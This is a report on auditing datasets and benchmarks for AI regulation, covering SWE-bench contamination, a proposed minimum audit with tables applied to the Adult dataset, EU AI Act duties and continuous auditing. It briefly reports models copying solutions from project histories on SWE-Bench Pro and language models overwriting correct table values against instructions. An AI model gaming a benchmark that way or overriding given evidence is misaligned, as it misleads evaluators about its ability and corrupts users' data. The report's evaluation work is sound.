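The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each comes from a real bug report in a public software project, and a model solves a task if its fix passes the project's tests. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate. In February 2026 it stopped reporting results on them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. Many tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Second, when OpenAI had another model question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details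 for some of them. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts this at about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. By September 2026 the top score was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), so the best model failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. A capable model could guess some of the missing details, but there is also evidence for a more worrying explanation, which is that models remember the fixes.

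*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how contaminated tasks affect the leaderboard. Without the tasks it identified as contaminated, the scores of the top ten systems fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related test. Scores fell most on the hardest tasks. On those that take a person one to four hours, every top-ten system on SWE-bench Verified lost more than 20% of its score.

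#### Keeping test items out of training data

Maintainers can reduce contamination by putting a password on the files or adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the benchmark from their training data. Both methods work only if other people cooperate. Writing new questions and keeping them private gives more protection, but outsiders then can't check the answers. A maintainer who does this should let an independent reviewer examine a random sample.

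### What venues and repositories require

Conferences and repositories mostly ask dataset creators for descriptions. In the Croissant file that NeurIPS requires, a creator can describe limitations and likely biases using only prose. The automated report for reviewers doesn't check the labels, so a dataset with 10% wrong labels could get as good a report as one with 1%. Croissant files can record a version number and a checksum, which identify a file but don't measure its quality. Hugging Face hosts many datasets that have no documentation.

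Under NeurIPS's ethics code, which Larson and Leach quote, dataset creators should minimise the exposure of personal information unless the people concerned have consented. This would be hard to enforce with software alone. Larson and Leach tried four commercial and open-source detectors, which missed between 3% and 30% of the documents that contained a Social Security number.

Maintainers of specialised collections can be more demanding, because every dataset in them has the same purpose. Liashkov and colleagues require each dataset in PaMIR, the collection of credit data, to have at least 1,000 rows and a default rate of at least 3%, and to pass their automated leakage tests. These minimums are modest, since a dataset that only just met them would contain 30 defaults, and a detection rate of 80% measured on all 30 would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

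Larson and Leach want any successor to RVL-CDIP to include a label error rate and an explanation of how its creators measured it. None of the NeurIPS requirements described here covers this.

### Versions, error reports and retirement

Two papers that name the same dataset can be using different data. Liashkov and colleagues found that the same loan records circulate online with different columns and numbers of rows. PaMIR therefore specifies an exact version of each source. It also stores the expected numbers of rows and defaults, along with a digital fingerprint of the original file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If a download doesn't match, the software stops with an error, so a researcher can't unknowingly test a model on different data.

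Maintainers should release a new version of the benchmark after each correction, and anyone who publishes a score should state which version they used. Maintainers also need to keep a public record of reported errors and their decision on each. Developers have the most reason to report questions that their own models fail, so a maintainer who relied on reports alone would repeat the bias in the Arabic audit. Anyone who has built another benchmark from the same questions also needs to see the corrections.

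When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

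In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presented a repaired version of the benchmark. Its creators reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%), leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours judging the problems that automated checks had flagged, or about 33 minutes per original task. That is little time for a test that many developers use to compare models, and the creators of the original could have done this work before release. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so developers have to run their models again.

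It makes sense to retire a benchmark when the best models have reached the highest score that errors in its answer key allow, or when contamination is so widespread that nobody can interpret the scores. By September 2026 the testing company vals.ai had archived SWE-bench Verified as saturated. Larson and Leach advise against retiring RVL-CDIP yet, because researchers have no other shared test of its size and would lose the ability to compare results. Until someone builds a successor, they recommend using the corrected version and reporting accuracy on documents from other sources. The successor could be much smaller than RVL-CDIP's 400,000 pages, since modern pretrained models need far fewer labelled examples.

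## Writing a minimum audit requirement and checking compliance

The maintainer of a single benchmark can choose checks that suit its data, but a regulator has to write a requirement that thousands of firms can follow for very different datasets and that outsiders can verify. The regulator therefore has reason to prefer measurements that have fixed formulas, cost little and give results that are hard to dispute.

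### A proposed minimum

A workable requirement could set a short list of measurements for every dataset and add others for systems that affect people or whose explanations people rely on. It would leave out measurements that are unsuitable as general requirements. If a result met a trigger, the provider would have to explain or investigate it, but the dataset would not automatically fail. Nobody has tested this combination of measurements, and the triggers and costs are rough judgements, so a regulator should try the requirement on real datasets before making it compulsory.

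Providers would report the following for every dataset used to train or test a high-risk system:

| Measurement | Uncertainty to report | Trigger for follow-up | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, number of rows, fingerprint, and each source's share of training | None for counts | The file differs from the one used in training | Under an hour |
| Missing rate for each column, by label | None for the file itself | One label's rate is at least twice another's | Under an hour |
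| Duplicates within the training set and between training and test sets | Result under a looser matching rule | More than 1% of test examples have a copy in the training set | Minutes for a table, days for text or images |
| Label error rate in a random sample | 95% interval, overall and for each label | The upper limit exceeds the rate that the provider said it could tolerate | 8 to 42 hours for 500 rows, at 1 to 5 minutes each |
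| Count of each label, and prevalence in the data and in actual use | Margin of error for the detection rate | Fewer than 100 rare cases in the test set, or an uncorrected difference in prevalence | An hour if figures for actual use exist |
| When each column becomes available, and its AUC on its own | Whether the check finds a planted leak | A column is unavailable at the time of the decision, or has an AUC above 0.95 | A few hours |
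| Groups of correlated features, with the measure and cut-off | Whether the groups recur in random samples of rows | Two features carry almost the same information | Under an hour |

These costs are for a table about the size of Adult, audited by staff who know the data. For text and images, recorded attributes such as source and language would replace columns. If no trusted answers exist for checking labels, the provider should write "not measured" and explain why.

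Systems that affect people need more. The last measurement in this table applies only if someone relies on feature attributions:

| Measurement | Uncertainty to report | Trigger for follow-up | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's size, and its share of the dataset and of the people affected | Margin of error for accuracy in the group | Fewer than 250 people in the test set, or a share less than three-quarters of the group's share of the people affected | Hours to days, mostly to find population figures |
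| Missing rates, label rates, sensitivity and precision by group | 95% interval for each gap | The interval excludes zero and the gap could affect decisions | A few hours |
| How well the other features predict a protected characteristic | Interval for the AUC on new rows | The result is clearly better than chance | A few hours, plus legal work on sensitive data |
| Flip rate for each pair of features across 30 retrained models | Number of models on each side | A flip rate above 10% for a feature that could be a main reason | Minutes for tree models, or 30 hours of computing if each model takes an hour to train |

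Some measurements are useful in particular cases but would make poor general duties:

| Measurement | Main problem | When to ask for it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum class balance | Many important outcomes really are rare | When comparing two versions of the same dataset | Minutes |
| Maximum variance inflation factor | The harm depends on sample size and on how people use the model | When someone will interpret a linear model's weights | Minutes |
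| Single overall quality score | A good average can hide one serious fault | When a firm tracks one dataset over time | Minutes |
| Minimum k for anonymity | One unusual person determines the result | Before a firm releases personal data | Minutes |
| Proof that a model never saw the test set | Detection methods are unreliable, and the next model may differ | When a benchmark score supports an important claim | Hours to weeks |
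| Retraining test for a large language model | Almost no auditor could pay for it | When the model is small enough to retrain | Up to the full cost of training, for every run |

### The requirement applied to Adult

| Measurement | Result for Adult | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Version and source | 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows, with no exact source named | Ask for the source |
| Missing values | 7.4% of rows are incomplete, with gaps about twice as common among low earners | Explain the difference |
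| Duplicates | 24 pairs in the training set, and no result for copies in the test set | Compare the two files |
| Label errors | Not measured | Find trusted incomes, which is probably impossible |
| Class balance | 24.1% high earners in the training set, and 3,846 high earners in the test set | Find the prevalence in the intended setting |
| Leakage | Missing values barely distinguish the labels (AUC 0.48) | Ask which columns a lender would have at the time |
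| Correlated features | Three groups, including two education columns with identical information | Interpret each group together |
| Group sizes | Women's share is 0.72 of their share of the 1994 labour force | Compare with loan applicants |
| Label rates by group | 10.9% for women and 30.6% for men, a ratio of 0.36 (0.34 to 0.38) | Investigate the cause |
| Proxies | The other features predict sex with an AUC of 0.935 | Test whether decisions use this information |
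| Explanations | 10 of 91 feature pairs were unstable in one test | Repeat with the real model if applicants receive reasons |

A firm with the right software could produce most of these numbers in a day. A buyer would be right to worry more about the blank entry for label errors than about the 24 duplicates. No result in the table would make the Adult dataset suitable for credit scoring.

### How the measurements relate to legal duties

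Most of these measurements could help a provider comply with the EU AI Act, although the Act rarely names them. A link to the Act is "direct" if a duty clearly concerns what the diagnostic measures, and "weak" if a provider could plausibly meet the duty without the diagnostic.

| Measurement | Duty it could help meet | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Label error rate | Data free of errors (Article 10) | Direct, but the Act sets no limit |
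| Missing values | Complete data (Article 10) | Direct, but the Act sets no limit |
| Group sizes | Sufficiently representative data (Article 10) | Direct |
| Results by group | Examination for bias (Article 10) and performance on groups (Article 13) | Direct, though Article 13 applies only "when appropriate" |
| Version and source | Origin of the data (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Direct, but the Act requires no fingerprint |
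| Proxies | Examination for bias (Article 10) | Indirect, because a proxy shows only that a model could discriminate |
| Duplicates and leakage | Appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | Indirect, because they affect whether the reported accuracy is believable |
| Class balance | Appropriate statistical properties (Article 10) | Weak, because the Act doesn't define these properties |
| Correlated features | Appropriate statistical properties (Article 10) | Weak, for the same reason |
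| Stability of explanations | Meaningful explanations (Article 86) and specific reasons for refusing credit (US Regulation B) | Weak, because neither requires a reason to survive retraining |

An authority would struggle to penalise a provider for omitting a measurement that is only weakly linked to a legal requirement. Guidelines or a harmonised standard could state explicitly that providers should make the measurement.

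#### Unstable explanations and Article 13

Caraker and colleagues argue that EU law already requires providers to disclose unstable feature rankings. They cite Article 13(3)(b)(ii) and write that a provider is in "potential non-compliance" if its features are correlated at all and it doesn't disclose the instability. They present this as their own interpretation, which no regulator has reviewed.

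Caraker and colleagues' argument combines two provisions. Point (ii) requires a provider to tell deployers what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and to describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect them. Point (iii) covers circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Caraker and colleagues attribute the wording about risks to point (ii), but it belongs to point (iii).

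Point (ii) is a poor basis for their claim. Retrained models can be equally accurate and still rank features differently, so an unstable ranking need not affect accuracy. Article 15 describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and doesn't mention explanations, which weakens any argument that an unstable ranking affects robustness. The model in use also behaves the same whether or not a retrained model would give a different explanation.

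Point (iii) could apply in some cases. Suppose a provider tells lenders to use SHAP scores to check whether its model relies on a proxy for ethnicity. If the check flags a problem with one training seed but not another, a lender could miss discrimination, which is a risk to a fundamental right. The provider would then have good reason to disclose the instability. Correlation between features would not trigger the duty alone, since almost every dataset has it and the rankings are often stable anyway.

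Two other points in the same list fit better. Point (iv) covers the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and point (vii) covers information that helps deployers interpret the output. Both apply only "where applicable" and neither mentions stability, but a provider that supplies SHAP-based reasons could sensibly report their flip rates under either. Caraker and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for systems whose explanations affect people's rights, but too broad as a general rule.

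### What practitioners report

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) describes interviews with 14 people in the EU who build machine-learning systems or work on compliance. The interviews were held between April and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Participants discussed their own work and some hypothetical cases, such as a model that performs badly for one group.

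Many knew roughly what the law expected but not which checks would satisfy it. Several said that attempts to make a model fairer rarely had clear acceptance criteria. A data scientist at a bank, describing pressure to release a model with known gaps, said, "It becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision." Teams commonly tested fairness with improvised scripts, and no organisation reported having a single tool that would meet Article 10's requirements on bias.

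Documentation took a lot of work too. One participant at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained technical work in plain language. The same participant said reconstructing a dataset's history would mean going through five teams and seven tools. In one firm, the technical staff and the lawyers each thought the other group was reviewing the procedures.

A standard list of measurements would address only some of this. Software could calculate the measurements whenever the data changed, which would be easier than reconstructing them before an inspection. But someone would still have to explain why the firm is allowed to use the data and decide what to do about a bad result. A requirement should therefore make a named person responsible for each follow-up.

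The study is small and relies on what participants said about their own organisations. Only one of them worked at a company with fewer than 500 employees, so the study provides little evidence about small firms.

A larger survey asked practitioners what an audit should contain. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 general requirements from 74 earlier studies and had 128 people rate them. These concern audits of robustness, meaning whether a system still behaves acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Five are about data:

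| Requirement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Check for missing values, errors, leakage, imbalance and other defects | 87.5% |
| Cover the relevant people, cases and operating conditions | 85.9% |
| Identify groups in the data and sources of bias | 83.6% |
| Document where the data came from and how people processed it | 81.3% |
| Use data-level fixes, such as cleaning, for robustness problems | 77.3% |

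The list overlaps considerably with the proposed minimum, but it doesn't mention correlation among features and gives no formulas or limits. It also requires auditors to test whether a fix worked, because cleaning the data can hide a weakness or create a new one.

The survey is weak evidence about priorities. Each of the 43 requirements had support from at least 72% of respondents, who rated them separately and never had to choose between them. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. The written comments are more informative. Several respondents wanted common measures and reporting but not identical tools, and one warned against "over-burdening low risk systems".

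### Pass marks, disclosure and thresholds set by use

A regulator that requires a measurement still has to decide whether a bad result should have consequences.

One option is a fixed pass mark. The Commission came close to this in 2021, when it proposed that datasets be complete and free of errors. Owotogbe and colleagues also favour common rules for what counts as acceptable, at least for similar claims about robustness. Firms would know in advance what they had to achieve, and an authority could treat competitors alike without arguing over each case. A clear limit would also help data scientists who have to negotiate over quality.

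But people can end up applying a numerical limit far beyond the purpose it was chosen for. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular fairness tools build in the US four-fifths rule, which doesn't suit other countries. For most of the measurements in the proposed minimum, researchers have not established what limit would prevent harm.

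Firms could also alter a dataset just to meet the threshold. Suppose a regulator required the share of women labeled high-income in Adult to be at least 80% of the share of men. A firm could comply by deleting about 5,950 of the 9,592 low-earning women. The ratio would rise from 0.36 to 0.80, but women would go from 33% to 18% of the table, and the data would describe their incomes less accurately. A regulator can make this harder by requiring several measurements and a count of the rows removed from each group.

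Regulators can require firms to disclose audit results without first agreeing on a pass mark. New York City's hiring law works this way, and Caraker and colleagues offer a template for disclosing unstable explanations. Published results also give regulators the evidence to set sensible limits later. However, a firm can report a terrible result and continue as before, and many readers won't know how bad the result is.

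Setting thresholds according to a dataset's use falls between these options. Japan's data quality guidebook takes this approach, and Owotogbe and colleagues recommend adapting limits to each field. Uses differ in the consequences of an error and in the precision a decision requires. If a hospital will buy a diagnostic system only if it is three percentage points more accurate than the current one, a test set with 5% wrong labels is probably too unreliable to show whether the system meets that requirement. However, a provider that sets its own threshold has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

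A regulator would probably do best to start by setting the formulas, requiring disclosure, and making each provider record and justify a threshold before measuring. It could challenge a threshold that was too lenient. Once enough providers in one field had reported results, it could replace their individual thresholds with a common one.

#### The burden on small firms

Many audit costs are fixed. The precision of an estimated label error rate depends mainly on how many rows the reviewers check, so a company with ten employees needs about as many expert hours as one with 10,000. Participants in Wang and Groth's study said that only large organisations could afford to build their own compliance tools.

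Free reference software and a short form would reduce this burden. A regulator could also accept less precision from small firms when the risks are modest. If reviewers checked 200 rows instead of 500 and found 8 errors, the 95% interval would run from 2.0% to 7.7%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out an error rate of 10%. Exempting small firms completely would be harder to justify, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the size of the company that built the model.

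### Whether AI agents make audits cheaper

The strongest recent evidence of savings comes from benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment. In 50 bioinformatics tasks where experts had already found 24 problems, five models together found 20 of the 24 at a total cost of $14.38, or about 29 cents per task. The best single model found 13.

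All five models also noticed a problem that the experts had missed in one task, where the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. But the models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or doubtful. In under an hour, a person went through the findings that matched none of the experts' and kept five clusters of likely problems. The expert's time would probably cost more than the models did, though both are cheap compared with a full manual review.

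Results for tabular data are less encouraging. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) compares seven ways of finding artificial errors added to financial, clinical and environmental datasets. A program that followed fixed rules achieved an F1 score of 0.561, against 0.421 for the best set-up with a language model. Ordinary code also costs almost nothing to run and gives the same count every time, but neither method is good enough to replace an auditor.

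An agent's success on a famous dataset such as Adult would be weak evidence that it could audit a bank's private loan file, because its language model may have been trained on the famous data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested language models on a table of films in which some cells held a range of years instead of one year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of the year errors. When the researchers replaced the names in the table with invented ones and left the ranges unchanged, it repaired only 18%. The model had evidently relied on information about the films from its training. The paper also cites earlier signs that language models have been trained on parts of Adult, mainly the column names and first rows.

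Agents can also damage correct data. Yang and colleagues listed well-known films with different directors and told the models to rely on the evidence in the table. Commercial systems still changed 0% to 40% of these names towards the real ones, depending on the model. An auditor should let an agent flag suspicious values but not overwrite them.

Agents can help check documentation, although they may save little time per dataset. *AgentFAIR* (2026) describes agents that score how well geospatial datasets are documented and how easily others can reuse them. Five runs on each of ten datasets gave identical scores 89% of the time on average, so if passing depended on the score, a dataset near the threshold might pass on one run and fail on the next. Human experts took between a few minutes and about 20 minutes per dataset, so automation matters mostly to someone with thousands of datasets to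 check.

For now, it makes sense for auditors to compute the statistics with ordinary code and use agents to write that code and compare the documentation with the data. Newer models may do better than those in these studies, but an agent can't supply the tax records needed to confirm the income labels in the Adult dataset.

### Verifying the results

Access determines what an auditor can verify. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors of AI systems should have at least *black-box access*, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box access protects trade secrets, works for many kinds of model and gives evidence about the system itself. But it isn't enough for a dataset audit, because an auditor can't count wrong training labels by querying the finished model.

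| Access | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Written report only | Arithmetic and consistency |
| Queries to the finished system | Results by group, using the auditor's own test cases |
| Approved code run on the provider's computers | Missing values, duplicates, class balance and correlation |
| Individual rows and trusted records | Label errors |
| Data, training code and settings | All of these, plus the stability of the provider's own explanations |

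Running approved code on the provider's computers is a reasonable compromise when the data are confidential. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend an access policy that states what the auditor could not inspect and how this limits the conclusion.

#### Samples and burden of proof

A provider can mislead an auditor by disclosing data selectively, so the auditor should draw the sample. The provider would first commit to a version of the dataset. A public random number would then determine which rows the auditor checks, so that neither side could influence the choice.

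Suppose a provider reports that 1% of its labels are wrong. The auditor checks 200 random rows and decides beforehand to challenge the claim if at least six have wrong labels. If the claim is true, the chance of a mistaken challenge is under 2%. If the true rate is 5%, the auditor has a 94% chance of challenging the claim.

Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in such tests to a legal presumption, because whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. The choice of assumption matters when evidence is limited. In the earlier example of 20 wrong labels among 500 rows, the interval included the 5% limit, so an authority could not prove a breach and the provider could not prove compliance. The law would have to specify who bears the burden. For systems that can seriously harm people, it should probably be the provider, which can pay for a larger sample.

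The two sides should also agree, before anyone sees the results, on a protocol that records the dataset version, the groups, the rule for matching duplicates, the reference model and its seeds, and the threshold for each trigger. Otherwise, someone could try several reasonable definitions and report the one that gives the most favourable result. The auditor may still run extra tests if something unexpected appears, but should label them as additions.

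#### Dataset fingerprints

A fingerprint lets an auditor confirm that a file hasn't changed since the provider committed to it. *The Article 10 verification gap*, Henry's post on a European Commission forum, proposes a version called a signed Merkle root. Software turns each row into a short code, then repeatedly combines the codes in pairs until one remains, which the provider signs. A change to any row would change the final code. For a table the size of Adult, the provider could prove that a particular row belongs to the file by revealing about 15 other codes, without showing the other rows.

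Article 74 gives authorities full access to the datasets when they need it. Henry, who founded the company Veraxis and submitted the proposal as a candidate standard, therefore overstates the problem in claiming that authorities have no independent technical means of checking what providers say about their data. It is fairer to ask whether authorities have enough staff and expertise to use that access.

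A fingerprint proves much less than an audit. A dataset can have a valid fingerprint even if it is full of wrong labels or the provider trained its model on different data. To check which data the provider used, an authority would need training records or would have to repeat the training. Fingerprints are still worth requiring because they take little work to produce, and without one an auditor can't be sure that two sets of results describe the same data.

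#### Continuous auditing

An audit can go out of date when a provider adds data or retrains its model. In 2024, Waltersdorfer and colleagues described AI audits as mostly manual, laborious and one-off. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification numbered TS 104 008, sets out an automated alternative:

1. The organisation under audit identifies the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system.
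2. It translates them into measurements and thresholds that software can apply, and interested parties review and approve this plan.
3. Software collects the evidence, compares it with the thresholds and reports any failures.
4. The organisation corrects the problems, and the next round of measurements checks whether the corrections worked.

A new round of assessment can begin on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as a large change in incoming data. The provider can assess itself, give the results to an independent assessor, or use them to seek certification. In the most automated version, a certification body's software would read the results continuously and could renew or withdraw a certificate.

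The provider could recount missing values and duplicates, and recalculate group sizes, for every new version of a dataset. Relabelling takes much longer, so reviewers could check the labels on a sample of the new rows each time and repeat the full check once a year. This schedule would help because the July 2026 amendment doesn't say whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

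The main weakness is that the audited organisation chooses the scope and leads the work on metrics and criteria. Outside approval helps only if the people who approve the plan understand it and can reject it. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum set of measurements and letting the organisation add others. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't require continuous auditing, but expects future harmonised standards to require something similar.

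Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. For error rates, the formula that Mbodji and colleagues use in SIEVE avoids this problem because its limits remain valid however often someone checks the results.
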